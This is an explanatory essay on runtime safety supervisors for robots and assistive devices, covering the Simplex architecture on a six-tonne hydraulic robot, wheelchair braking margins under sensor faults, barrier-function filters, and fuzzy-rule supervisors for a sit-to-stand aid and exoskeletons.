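A wheeled robot on level ground can usually stop without harming anyone, so its designers don't face the difficult choice between a stiff joint and a loose one that designers of prosthetic knees do. For wheeled robots, the difficulty is starting the fallback early enough, because a heavy machine needs room to stop.

The Simplex architecture addresses this timing problem. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its parts as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simpler controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on critical systems. It also suits neural networks, which are similarly unproven.

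### A six-tonne robot with two controllers

Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, apply the idea to a 6,000 kg off-road robot that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. On each side, an electric motor drives a pump, which drives hydraulic motors in the wheels. Because this chain is hard to model with equations, they recorded a million pairs of motor speed and resulting wheel speed for each side and trained a small neural network on them. The network takes the desired wheel speed and outputs the motor speed that should produce it.

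The supervisor monitors only the difference between the measured and requested wheel speeds on each side of the robot. In the test of the full system, the limit on this error started at 0.04 m/s and narrowed to 0.02 m/s over roughly ten seconds. If the error reaches the limit, the supervisor switches the network off for the rest of the session and starts a robust adaptive controller, a conventional feedback controller that copes better with disturbances but follows the requested speed less accurately. This fallback has its own, wider limit, which narrows from 0.10 towards 0.04 m/s, and it corrects more strongly as the error approaches that limit. If the error reaches the wider limit too, the robot shuts down.

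Shahna and Mattila first tested each controller separately. The neural network drove the robot around a circle of about 6 metres radius for 200 seconds and stayed within its error limit. The adaptive controller drove the same circle with larger errors, but stayed within its own limit even when the researchers raised the motor commands 8% above its output. In the last test, the robot followed an S-shaped path with both controllers on board. At 82 seconds the researchers raised the commands by 15%, the network's error crossed its limit, and the supervisor switched to the adaptive controller. About two seconds later, the adaptive controller had brought the wheels back near the target speed.

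That is one successful switch on a real machine. The shutdown never triggered, and every sensor worked throughout.

A faulty speed sensor can affect the supervisor and the fallback, which both calculate the error from the measured speed, but not the network, which receives only the requested speed while driving. In the last test, the left wheels were turning at about 0.15 m/s. If the speed measurement on that side had dropped to zero, the error would have jumped to 0.15 m/s, past both limits, and the robot would have shut down, which is reasonable for a machine that can stand still. If the measurement had frozen at the requested value, the error would have stayed at zero and the supervisor would not have detected the 15% disturbance.

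The proof behind the fallback uses a quantity that grows without bound as the error *e* approaches the wider limit *o*:

*V* = ½ log(*o*² / (*o*² − *e*²)) + a term for the adaptive part

Shahna and Mattila show that d*V*/d*t* ≤ −*μV* + *ℓ*, where *μ* is positive and *ℓ* grows with the disturbance. *V* therefore stays finite, which keeps the error inside the limit. In theory, this works for any bounded disturbance, provided the motors can deliver any correction the controller commands. Real motors can't, so the shutdown is there for corrections beyond their capacity.

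The fallback tolerates a larger error than the network, so it can take over before the error reaches its own limit. At 82 seconds, the system switched away from the network at an error of 0.02 m/s, while the fallback could still accept about 0.045 m/s. But the researchers set both limits by hand, and the limits apply only to how closely the robot matches its requested speed. A robot that matches it perfectly can still run into somebody if the path planner sends it the wrong way.

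### The guarantee and its premises

Without the hydraulics, the safety argument for a Simplex design is short. Assume the system starts in the recoverable set, and that:

1. the estimated state differs from the true state by no more than a known error;
2. from every state in the recoverable set, the fallback keeps the system safe;
3. the supervisor switches before any state compatible with the estimate lies outside that set.

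Then the system stays safe. Until the switch, the true state is one of those compatible with the estimate, and all of them are recoverable. After the switch, the fallback keeps the system safe. Like the theorem that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the argument does not depend on how the learned controller works. Safety therefore depends entirely on the sensors, the model of the fallback and the timing.

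Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a similar argument for self-driving cars. They assume that the safety layer's check never passes an unsafe action, that there is always a safe action that keeps the car in a manageable set of states, and that the safety software is operating within its stated limits. The proof is short because every action that reaches the car either has passed the check or is the safe action. A failed sensor would break the assumption about operating limits, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

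Those limits can be narrow even when the sensor works. The laser-based obstacle detector that Bansal and colleagues build on is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The taller the obstacle, the farther away it can be. The car's guaranteed safe speed follows from that distance, and a wheelchair approaching a low step would have the same kind of limit.

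The argument also holds only if the fallback is running when the supervisor switches to it. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network in one isolated partition of a chip, and the monitor, the simple controller, and the sensor and motor connections in another. If the network's operating system crashes or its output arrives late, the second partition can still control the machine. A broken sensor can still make both controllers fail.

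### A wheelchair and a wall

A powered wheelchair makes the premises concrete. Suppose that a learned controller is driving it towards a wall at 1.0 m/s, its maximum speed. The fallback is to brake at 1.0 m/s². The supervisor and brakes together need 0.1 seconds to respond, and the range sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

With speed *v*, braking *a*, delay *τ* and range error *ε*, the supervisor has to brake when the sensor reading falls to

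*v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ* + *ε* = 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65 m.

In the worst case, the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.05 m and the chair stops just as it reaches the wall. A designer would add some clearance for the user's feet. The recoverable set here is every combination of distance and speed from which the chair can still stop in time.

If one of the premises is false, the chair hits the wall even though the supervisor follows its rule exactly. In the rows about brakes and delay, the sensor also overestimates the distance by 0.05 m.

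| What the designer got wrong | Assumed | Actual | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range error | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Braking, and so the recoverable set | 1.0 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² | 0.55 m/s |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.45 m/s |

Errors in the recoverable set can be much worse than this. Going down a 1-in-12 ramp, a common upper limit for wheelchair access, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the braking if the brakes apply the same force as on level ground, and the braking distance grows from 0.5 m to 2.7 m. A person walking towards the chair at 1.0 m/s also covers another 1.1 m while the chair reacts and stops, so braking would have to begin when the person is 1.75 m away.

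### Losing the sensor on the way to the wall

When the range sensor stops sending readings, a simple supervisor keeps using the last one until a timeout of 0.3 seconds expires, then brakes. The chair covers 0.3 m in that time. If the last reading was just above the braking threshold, the supervisor will start braking 0.3 m too late, so the threshold has to rise from 0.65 m to 0.95 m. The chair then brakes 0.3 m farther from the wall on every approach, even when the sensor works.

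Most of that drawback comes from treating an old reading as current. During a dropout, the uncertainty in the chair's position grows, and the supervisor can calculate by how much. If the last reading was 2.0 m, the wall was at least 1.95 m away. A second later the chair may have travelled up to 1.0 m, so the true distance could be anything from 0.95 to 2.05 m. The supervisor has to brake when the lower end of this range reaches 0.60 m, the distance the chair needs to react and stop. That happens 1.35 seconds after a last reading of 2.0 m, or 0.15 seconds after one of 0.80 m.

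This way, a dropout needs no fixed waiting period, and the threshold for a working sensor can return to 0.65 m. The supervisor switches to the simpler controller when the worst state consistent with the data reaches the edge of the recoverable set, even if the best estimate is well inside it.

How fast the uncertainty grows depends on which sensors are left. If the wheel sensors still measure speed to within 0.05 m/s, the error in the chair's position grows by at most 0.05 m each second. An accelerometer is a much poorer substitute because the position error it causes grows with the square of time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² gives a position error of 0.05 m after one second and 0.45 m after three.

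Both methods fail if the sensor freezes and keeps sending 2.0 m with a fresh time stamp each time. The timeout never expires because data keep arriving, and the calculated range of distances never widens because the readings never appear old. About two seconds after the sensor freezes, the chair hits the wall at 1.0 m/s. The supervisor assumes a known measurement error of 0.05 m, but the actual error climbs to 2.0 m. Raising the braking threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 m does not prevent the collision.

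The supervisor can use the wheel sensors to detect the fault. Once the chair has rolled more than 0.10 m towards the wall, two errors of 0.05 m can no longer explain an unchanged distance reading. At full speed this takes a tenth of a second, so the supervisor could catch the fault while the chair is still well away from the wall. But the check relies on working wheel sensors and a fixed obstacle. If the chair were following someone at walking pace, the distance could stay the same without any fault, and the check would raise a false alarm.

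### Safety filters and measurement error

The wheelchair's supervisor either brakes fully or does nothing. A safety filter adjusts the command more gradually. Many such filters rely on a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the boundary *h* is large and the rule permits almost anything. Near the boundary it lets *h* fall only slowly, and at the boundary it does not let *h* fall at all.

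For the wheelchair, *h* can be the distance *d* to the wall. If the chair drives towards the wall at speed *v*, *h* falls at rate *v* and the rule becomes *v* ≤ *αd*. With *α* set to 1 per second, the rule never requires more than the available braking of 1.0 m/s². The chair may drive at full speed until it is 1.0 m from the wall, and must then slow in proportion to the distance, reaching half speed at 0.5 m. A full stop takes only 0.5 m if delay and error are ignored, so the filter intervenes earlier than the Simplex supervisor would, but the user feels the chair slow gently instead of stopping suddenly.

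This version relies on the true distance. A measurement-robust control barrier function requires the condition to hold for every state compatible with the reading. In its usual form, the designer adds a safety term to the rule:

d*h*/d*t* + *αh* ≥ *ε*(*A* + *B*|*u*|)

The filter evaluates the left side at the estimated state. The measurement error is at most *ε*, the command is *u*, and *A* and *B* are limits on how quickly the left side can change with the state. For the wheelchair, *A* is 1 per second and *B* is zero, so the rule reduces to *v* ≤ *d* − 0.05, where *d* is now the measured distance. The chair starts to slow at 1.05 m instead of 1.0 m. If the error also makes the effect of a command uncertain, *B* is not zero, and the filter restricts large commands more.

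The same formula can handle a dropout by letting *ε* grow with the distance the chair may have travelled since the last reading. If that reading was 2.0 m, the permitted speed is 1.95 m/s minus 1 m/s for each metre of that distance. The filter leaves the chair at full speed for the first 0.95 m, then slows it towards a stop before the wall. It again fails to detect a frozen reading, because *ε* stays at 0.05 m.

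*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to prefer a Simplex design to a barrier-function filter on small computers. Finding a barrier function for a machine with limited motors is an open problem except in simple cases. The filter must also solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and there may be no solution that satisfies both the safety rule and the motor limits. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can make the correction switch rapidly on and off, which wears out the motors. These problems aren't serious for a wheelchair in front of a wall, but they would be for a device with many joints.

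### When the fallback takes over too often

The wider the safety margin, the more often the supervisor can overrule a learned controller that is working correctly. A wheelchair that stops 0.95 m from any solid object, for example, cannot reach a desk. Bansal and colleagues make the same criticism of Perception Simplex, an earlier design of this kind that can intervene only with a full stop. They say it can seriously reduce a car's performance even when the learned component has no fault.

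Varying the margin with speed solves part of the problem, because the required margin shrinks quickly as the wheelchair slows. At 0.3 m/s it needs only about 0.22 m, including the distance it travels in the 0.3 seconds needed to notice a dropout. A learned controller that slows down early enough could drive right up to the desk without triggering the fallback.

When a proposed action breaks a safety rule, Bansal and colleagues' safety layer first sends that rule to the learned part and requests a new proposal. It applies its own safe action only if the new proposal also fails the check. Their theorem covers this extra step because the second proposal has to pass the same check as the first. The extra calculation takes time, and on the wheelchair each 0.1 seconds of delay would add 0.1 m to the margin at full speed.

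A more ambitious approach calculates the recoverable set more accurately and uses more than one fallback. Jäger and colleagues did both for a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its route. Before the robot drives, their software divides the possible combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. For each cell, it calculates where a given fallback could take the robot over the next 3.5 seconds. The cell counts as recoverable if every possible path stays within 1 m of the route and reaches a central region in which the fallback provably settles. If a cell fails this test, the software splits it and tests the smaller pieces. The calculation for one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

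The result depends on how sharply the route bends, so the software repeats the calculation for different ranges of curvature. On the road, the supervisor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets that apply to it. The resulting recoverable set is larger than one that has to be valid for every bend.

The two fallbacks were versions of the same conventional path-following rule. One drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. In each cycle, the supervisor predicted where the main controller's next command would take the robot. It allowed the command if at least one fallback could recover from there, and otherwise handed control to the last fallback that had passed this check.

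The researchers then injected faults by reversing the steering of the main controller, which in these tests was itself a conventional path follower. In an idealised simulation with 1,000 runs per setting, the robot always stayed within 1 m of the route. When the supervisor took over, the robot was on average 0.44 m off the route with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one or the other. Adding the second fallback therefore let the main controller stray around 10% further before being overridden.

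The real robot needed much more margin than the idealised model did. In the ideal simulation, predicting one control cycle ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough. Jäger and colleagues repeated the test on circular routes, first in a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise and then on the hardware:

| How far ahead the supervisor predicted | Largest deviation, simulation with slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
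|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for its model, but the model left out wheel slip and slow motors, so the calculated recoverable set was too large for the real robot. A longer look-ahead horizon compensated for this. The researchers found the right length by trial, so the physical robot's safety depends more on the tests than on the proof.

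With a horizon of 0.5 seconds, the real robot broke the limit only when both fallbacks were available, in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to the supervisor switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The design with both fallbacks gave the main controller the most freedom in simulation, but it was also the first to break the limit on the real robot. Evidently, some of the caution that looks excessive in simulation helps prevent violations on a real robot.

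In a final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the supervisor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Excluding the start and finish, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the route over three runs on an urban course. The supervisor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Its decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle. The test had only three runs and no injected faults, but it shows that a decent learned controller can work under a supervisor with a large margin without constant interruptions.

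### Giving control back

The six-tonne robot never returned control to its network. A permanent switch is simple and prevents repeated switching between controllers, but after a single gust or patch of mud, the user loses the better controller for the rest of the day.

If the fallback can return control to the neural network, the condition for doing so should be stricter than the condition for taking over, an approach called hysteresis. For example, a wheelchair that brakes at 0.65 m might return control only when the way ahead is clear for 1.0 m, so that small errors around the threshold can't cause rapid switching. Other designs blend the two controllers' commands gradually. Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot is well inside the central region where the fallback provably settles. They tried three values for how far inside the robot had to be and found no consistent difference.

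The rule depends on the robot's position, not on whether the fault has gone. On one circular route, the supervisor intervened 28 times, although the researchers injected at most ten faults. Some interventions on circular routes were false alarms, but the count suggests that the robot sometimes recovered, returned to a controller that was still faulty, and left the route again.

Repeated switching can also keep a robot from ever finishing its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) addresses this for a robot that drives to a target. The robot's learned controller, trained by trial and error, chooses accelerations from a fixed list. The supervisor keeps a score that reaches zero at the target. It can check an action only after the robot has carried it out, so a bad action may already have raised the score by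 the time the fallback starts. The researchers call this rise a debt. The fallback must lower the score by more than the largest possible debt before the learned controller may drive again.

Suppose the score can be at most 10, a bad action can raise it by at most 0.5, and the fallback must lower it by 1.5. Each complete cycle then lowers the score by at least 1.0. Because the score can't fall below zero, there can be at most 11 recoveries before the robot reaches the target. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state and relies on mathematical conditions that the researchers did not verify for the real robot.

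In 20 simulated drives with the debt rule, the robot reached the target every time. Without the rule, it reached the target 18 times, and in the other two drives the supervisor stopped because it had no permitted way to continue. The learned controller and the fallback each reached the target in all 20 drives when used alone, so the debt rule avoided a problem that supervision had introduced, and the simulations don't show any benefit from supervision itself. Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials with a real 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback took control eight times, and the learned controller regained it each time.

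All of these return rules use the measured state to decide whether the trouble is over, but after a sensor fault that measurement may be wrong. A range sensor with a loose cable may work again for ten seconds and then fail on the way to the next wall. A supervisor would need separate evidence that the sensor has recovered, such as a period of readings that agree with the movement of the wheels. Without such evidence, a permanent switch is probably better, even though it could leave a wheelchair user stranded far from home. A slow manual mode would reduce that risk, because a user who can see the way and work a joystick could steer the chair home without the range sensor. At 0.2 m/s, the chair needs only 0.04 m to react and stop.

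## A sit-to-stand aid supervised by fuzzy rules

On the wheeled robots, the supervisor usually switches control entirely from one controller to the other. A fuzzy supervisor can also mix two behaviours. The conditions in its if-then rules can be partly true, so several rules can apply at once with different weights.

*A reactive robotized interface for lower limb rehabilitation* (Saint-Bauzel, Pasqui and Monteil, 2009) describes a supervisor of this kind for MONIMAD, a robot that helps people stand up from a chair. The robot resembles a motorised walking frame, with a wheeled base and two arms that end in handles. The handles first pull the person gently forward, then rise to walking height.

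The controller that the fuzzy rules supervise is conventional. It moves the handles along a preset path or lets them yield to the user's hands, and a few short equations describe both behaviours. If any part of the system can be called learned, it is the supervisor, which the researchers tuned on recordings of ten healthy people, aged 25 on average, who stood up at normal speed and then as fast as they could.

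### Inputs, rules and control modes

Sensors in the handles measure how hard the user pushes and pulls, and a force plate under the feet measures the force on the ground. The software uses the plate's readings to calculate the centre of pressure, the point on the floor where the ground force effectively acts. When the user is about to fall, this point moves rapidly towards the edge of the feet in the direction of the fall. The supervisor also uses how quickly the forces change.

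Each rule combines several of these signals. For example, one rule classifies the person as rising if the vertical ground force is extremely low, the horizontal handle force is low and the vertical handle force has a high rate of change. "Low" and "high" are fuzzy sets, so a reading can belong to each to a degree between 0 and 1.

The supervisor has two outputs. One identifies the phase of standing up, and the other measures instability and stays near zero while the user is stable. Together they select one of four control modes:

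| Mode | When it applies | What the handles do |
|---|---|---|
| Admittance | The user is seated and positioning the handles | Yield to the user's hands |
| Normal | The user starts to stand up | Follow a smooth preset path |
| Return | The user gives up and sits back down | Go back to the starting position |
| Stabilization | The user is losing balance | Stop rising and move horizontally to counter the fall |

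In normal mode, the instability output also acts as a weight:

handle position = preset path + *s* × (response to the user's hands)

When *s* is zero, the handles follow the path exactly. As *s* grows, the user's hands can move the handles further from the path. The robot can therefore begin to give way before it stops rising. The researchers limit their claims to loss of balance, and say that the system cannot act if the user faints.

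### Two rules, worked through

A simplified supervisor with made-up numbers shows how fuzzy inference works. It sets the speed at which the handles rise, using two rules:

1. If the centre of pressure is well inside the feet and the pull on the handles is light, rise at 10 cm/s.
2. If the centre of pressure is near the front edge of the feet, rise at 2 cm/s.

The first step is to calculate each condition's membership value, which is how true the condition is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "near the edge" has a membership of 1 up to 2 cm from the edge, falling linearly to 0 at 7 cm. The membership of "well inside" is 1 minus that value. A "light" pull has a membership of 1 up to 50 newtons, falling linearly to 0 at 150 newtons. If the centre of pressure is 4 cm from the edge and the user pulls with 100 newtons, "near the edge" has a membership of 0.6, "well inside" 0.4 and "light" 0.5.

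The second step gives each rule a weight. Rule 1 has two conditions joined by "and", so the supervisor multiplies their memberships: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Rule 2 has only one condition, so its weight is 0.6. (Some designs take the smaller membership instead of the product, which would give rule 1 a weight of 0.4.)

The last step combines the two speeds in a weighted average:

(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 4.0 cm/s

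If the centre of pressure moves to 3 cm from the edge, the speed drops to 2.9 cm/s. The handles slow down smoothly as the user leans forward, with no sudden change at a threshold. Engineers call this type of fuzzy inference zero-order Sugeno inference because each rule's output is a fixed number.

### The clinical test

Saint-Bauzel and colleagues tested MONIMAD in a rehabilitation hospital on six men and four women with multiple sclerosis, which had affected their balance and coordination. All could stand up with another person's help and had little or no weakness in their arms. They sat with their feet on the force plate, held the handles and stood up whenever they wanted.

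The patients made between 2 and 15 attempts each and succeeded in 83 of 97. The researchers attribute many of the failures to the position of the handles. At first, patients tended to place them too high and too far from the body, where supporting their weight took too much strength. With the handles beside their hips, they could stand up without trouble.

The study did not compare the supervisor with any alternative, so the 86% success rate is weak evidence that the supervisor helped. The same patients might have done as well with handles that only followed the preset path.

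Stabilization mode, the most important mode for safety, had the weakest test. The researchers tried it in the laboratory but not on patients, because they saw no acceptable way to put a patient off balance. In one clinical recording, the mode started at the beginning of the movement and shifted the path horizontally, but this doesn't show that it can stop a fall.

The phase output was also less steady with patients than in simulation. The researchers added a filter that uses the highest of the last ten values, which delays the supervisor by up to 100 milliseconds. Because the output normally rises from one phase to the next, the filter removes brief drops, and it could also remove those caused by a short sensor dropout. But it would extend a false upward spike from one sample to ten samples.

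The seventh patient's case was the closest to a sensor failure. Spasticity in one of her legs made the foot sensor unusable, so fuzzy control was not possible. She made only two attempts, and one succeeded. The supervisor lacked a natural fallback, a reduced set of rules that used the handles alone.

### What a rule table guarantees

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest outputs of its rules. In the two-rule example, the handles therefore rise at between 2 and 10 cm/s, and no sensor fault can push the speed outside this range as long as at least one rule applies. This guarantee needs no model of the robot or the user. However, it amounts to a clamp on the output, so it still permits a speed of 10 cm/s while the user is tipping forward.

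If the centre of pressure reading sticks at 7 cm while the user keeps pulling with 100 newtons, rule 1 has a weight of 0.5 and rule 2 has a weight of zero. The handles then rise at 10 cm/s however far the user leans. They would rise at the same speed if rule 1 had a weight of only 0.01, because dividing by the total weight cancels the weight of a single active rule, however weak the evidence for it.

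The table can also have gaps. If the centre of pressure is 8 cm from the edge and the user pulls with 200 newtons, neither rule applies and the average becomes zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose an output for such cases. *Prototype of Robotic Device for Mobility Assistance for the Elderly* describes a robotic cane whose fuzzy system commanded no movement when it had too little sensor information to act safely. That is reasonable for a cane, but a person halfway out of a chair may need the handles to keep supporting them.

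A limit on the command does not make the motion stable either. Mixing two stable behaviours can even produce an unstable one. Let *x* be the handles' distance from their path and *y* the user's lean, in suitable units, and suppose that they change as follows:

| | Change in *x* per second | Change in *y* per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | −*x* + 10*y* | −*y* |
| Rule 2 alone | −*x* | 10*x* − *y* |
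| Equal weights | −*x* + 5*y* | 5*x* − *y* |

Under either rule alone, both *x* and *y* go to zero, with *y* going first under rule 1 and *x* first under rule 2. But if the rules have equal weights and *x* and *y* both start at 1, each begins to grow at 4 per second, and the growth accelerates.

To rule this out, engineers need a model of the device and a proof. In a Takagi-Sugeno model, each rule has its own linear equations of motion, like those in the table, and the fuzzy weights mix them. In a Lyapunov proof, engineers look for a quantity *V* that is zero at the resting point and, everywhere else, positive and decreasing over time, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In the simplest version, a single *V* must decrease under every rule's equations. It then decreases under any mixture, because its rate of change is the weighted average of the individual rates, which are all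 negative. No such *V* exists for the two rules in the table, since their equal mixture is unstable.

A stable system can fail this test because the test covers mixtures that may never occur in use. *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2024) adds that requiring stability over a broad region is too strict when the real system is stable only near its resting point. *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives conditions that hold exactly when the model is stable near that point. A designer can't determine from such a result alone how far a user can lean before the guarantee ends.

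The proof also depends on how well the model describes the device and the person holding it. In *Adaptive Sliding-Mode Controller with Grey Wolf Optimization*, Zheng, Soleimani Amiri and colleagues (2026) give a Lyapunov proof for a leg exoskeleton in which fuzzy rules adjust the strength of a conventional controller, without a Takagi-Sugeno model. Their proof shows that the tracking error shrinks towards zero if the controller's gain exceeds a bound on the disturbances, which include the torque from the user's own muscles. They assume this bound exists but do not calculate it. They warn that the guarantee may not hold under severe impacts, when the motors reach their limits, or outside the planned range of movement. Their four test subjects were healthy, and a patient's muscle spasm could be a much harder case. A frozen joint sensor would be a separate problem, because the proof uses the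 true joint angles.

### How much weight the fallback needs

A supervisor could use fuzzy weights to mix a learned controller's commands with those of a fallback. Suppose the learned controller commands the handles to rise at 10 cm/s, the fallback commands 2 cm/s, and the highest safe speed for the user's posture is 6 cm/s. If the supervisor takes a weighted average of the two commands, the fallback needs a weight of at least 0.5 to keep the handles within the safe speed.

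Let *u* be the list of motor commands, and suppose a command is safe when *a*·*u* ≤ *b*, where *a* is a list of fixed coefficients and *b* is the limit. (For a single speed, *a* is 1.) The learned command gives *a*·*u* = *L*, which is above *b*, and the fallback command gives *F*, which is below it. With weight *w* on the fallback, the mixture gives

*a*·*u* = (1 − *w*)*L* + *wF* = *L* − *w*(*L* − *F*).

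This is at most *b* when

*w* ≥ (*L* − *b*) / (*L* − *F*).

For the handles, the fallback needs a weight of at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. If the supervisor calculates the limit from noisy readings, the designer has to subtract a margin from it. With a margin of 1 cm/s, the limit *b* falls to 5 cm/s and the required weight rises to 0.625.

The fuzzy rules from the earlier example do not always meet this condition. With the centre of pressure 4 cm from the edge, the slow rule has 0.6 of a total weight of 0.8, or 75%, which is enough for a speed limit of either 5 or 6 cm/s. At 5 cm from the edge, its share is 57% and the handles rise at 5.4 cm/s, which is within the higher limit but exceeds the lower one. A designer would have to check every combination of readings, or have the supervisor calculate the minimum weight in each cycle and never go below it. The second option seems better because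 it leaves the rules free to be more cautious.

As the limit approaches the fallback's speed, the required weight approaches 1. The mixture then becomes a hard switch, which *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats as a special case of blending. If the limit drops to 1 cm/s, the formula gives a weight of 1.125, and no mixture is safe because even the fallback is too fast. When several limits apply, the supervisor must use the largest of the required weights, and the fallback must satisfy every limit.

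The condition covers only the command at one moment, so it does not show that the device stays in its recoverable set. The safety argument for the Simplex architecture does not apply either, because it relies on the fallback acting alone after the switch. With a weight of 0.625 on the fallback, the learned controller still supplies more than a third of the command.

### When averaging two safe commands causes a collision

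Suppose a wheelchair must turn at least 18 degrees left or right to miss an obstacle directly ahead. The learned controller steers 20 degrees left and the fallback steers 20 degrees right. Either command alone is safe, but averaging them with equal weights drives the chair straight into the obstacle. The chair hits it at any fallback weight between 0.05 and 0.95.

The blending condition does not help here because the safe commands lie in two separate groups, and a single limit of the form *a*·*u* ≤ *b* can describe only one of them. A gradual handover makes the problem worse because fading from the left turn to the right turn passes through every weight in between, including the unsafe ones. The supervisor should first select one side. The fallback then has to plan a turn to the same side, which makes the mixture safe at any weight.

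*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) makes the same criticism of systems that average a person's steering with an automatic planner's, a common method in assistive wheelchairs. Trying to fix this with a collision guard that ignores unsafe human commands can block good commands too, as a thought experiment in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) shows. A person steering a robot through a crowd hears that a lift is coming and heads straight for it, knowing the way will clear. The guard rejects the command because the crowd is still in the way, and the robot swerves to the edge, where it gets caught as people move towards the lift.

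Trautman instead proposes predicting several possible paths for both the person and the robot, then choosing the combination that best balances safety, efficiency and agreement between them. This avoids averaging a left turn with a right turn, but it requires a good model of what the person intends. Missing or delayed commands make that intention harder to predict.

Averaging could cause a subtler error in MONIMAD, where the first output rises with each phase of standing up. If the supervisor averages its rules' outputs, evidence split between an early phase and a late one could produce an intermediate value, which represents a phase that no rule identified.

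### A supervised rehabilitation mechanism under noise

Researchers still study fuzzy supervisors. In *Evaluation of a Fuzzy-Supervised PID Controller for a Parallel Rehabilitation Mechanism* (September 2026), Banyai, Banyai and Brisan simulated a mechanism in which three motorised rods tilt a platform to exercise a patient's joint. Each rod has a conventional PID controller, which responds to the position error, its accumulated past values and its rate of change. The supervisor combines 25 rules using the same Sugeno average as the two-rule example. It can strengthen the response to the error by up to 20% and the response to its rate of change by up to 33%.

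Under a constant external load, supervision reduced the largest error by 9% to 10%. In ordinary movement, it lowered the average error by only 0.25%. The researchers then added random noise to the error signals, with a base-level standard deviation of 0.01 mm in position and 0.10 mm/s in speed.

| Noise level | Change in root-mean-square error | Change in largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the base level | −0.26% | −0.36% |
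| Base level | −0.50% | −0.46% |
| Twice the base level | +0.10% | +1.87% |

The small advantage disappeared at the highest noise level. Banyai and colleagues note that a supervisor that relies on the error's rate of change is sensitive to measurement quality. But they used only one noise sequence, so differences this small could be due to chance.

They did not simulate a sensor dropout, and they say their design does not formally guarantee fault tolerance if a sensor fails. If a position sensor froze while the target kept moving, the apparent error would grow, and the rules would make the controller push harder to correct an error that might not exist. The caps on the two adjustments would limit the extra force.

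### Fuzzy rules that choose how hard to help

A missing muscle signal could cause a similar problem in the knee exoskeleton from *Model Predictive Control for Human-Centred Lower Limb Robotic Assistance* (Caulcrick, Huo and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports tests on three healthy people sitting down. The device estimates the user's knee torque from EMG, and four fuzzy rules compare this torque with the direction of the planned movement. If the two agree, the exoskeleton assists and leaves room for the user's own effort. If they oppose each other, it becomes compliant to avoid resisting the user. If the torque is near zero, the rules treat the user as relaxed, and the exoskeleton follows the planned movement firmly.

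An electrode that came loose and read zero would probably look like a relaxed muscle, and the exoskeleton would then switch to its firmest mode even if the user was resisting. A separate part of the controller limits the knee's angle, speed and torque in every mode. This is sensible because the limits don't depend on the rules selecting the right mode. That part of the controller predicts the knee's motion with a conventional mathematical model, so this too is a test of fuzzy rules supervising a conventional controller.

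### A wheelchair with a learned part and a formal check

In *A Hybrid Modeling and Control Framework for Intelligent Wheelchairs*, Elbazzazi, Dahamou and Daoui (2026) use a small neural network to clean up noisy commands from a joystick, a breath sensor and an EEG headset, which records brain activity. Fuzzy rules then check the cleaned commands. A second learned component, trained by trial and error in simulation, adjusts the wheelchair's sensitivity according to whether the user is steady, shaky or tired.

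A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, has final control over whether the aid moves or stops. Here the places stand for conditions such as "moving", "stopped" and "emergency". The researchers checked all six states the net can reach and confirmed that none combines motion with an emergency. This result holds for any output of the neural network, so it is stronger than a test on examples.

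But the proof is about tokens, and a real chair keeps rolling after the token has left "moving". The design's example threshold for detecting an obstacle is 0.4 m. The wheelchair in the earlier braking example needed 0.65 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, and it could stop within 0.4 m only from about 0.74 m/s or less. The Petri net also includes a sensor fault as a reason to enter the emergency state, but Elbazzazi and colleagues do not explain how the chair would detect one, and a frozen range sensor might never trigger that state.

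They compared three versions of the design in ten simulated runs of 30 seconds per setting, with artificial input signals and no users:

| Version | Commands executed correctly | Actions that avoided unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 88% | 70% |
| Petri net alone | 100% | 100% |
| Full design | 94% | 100% |

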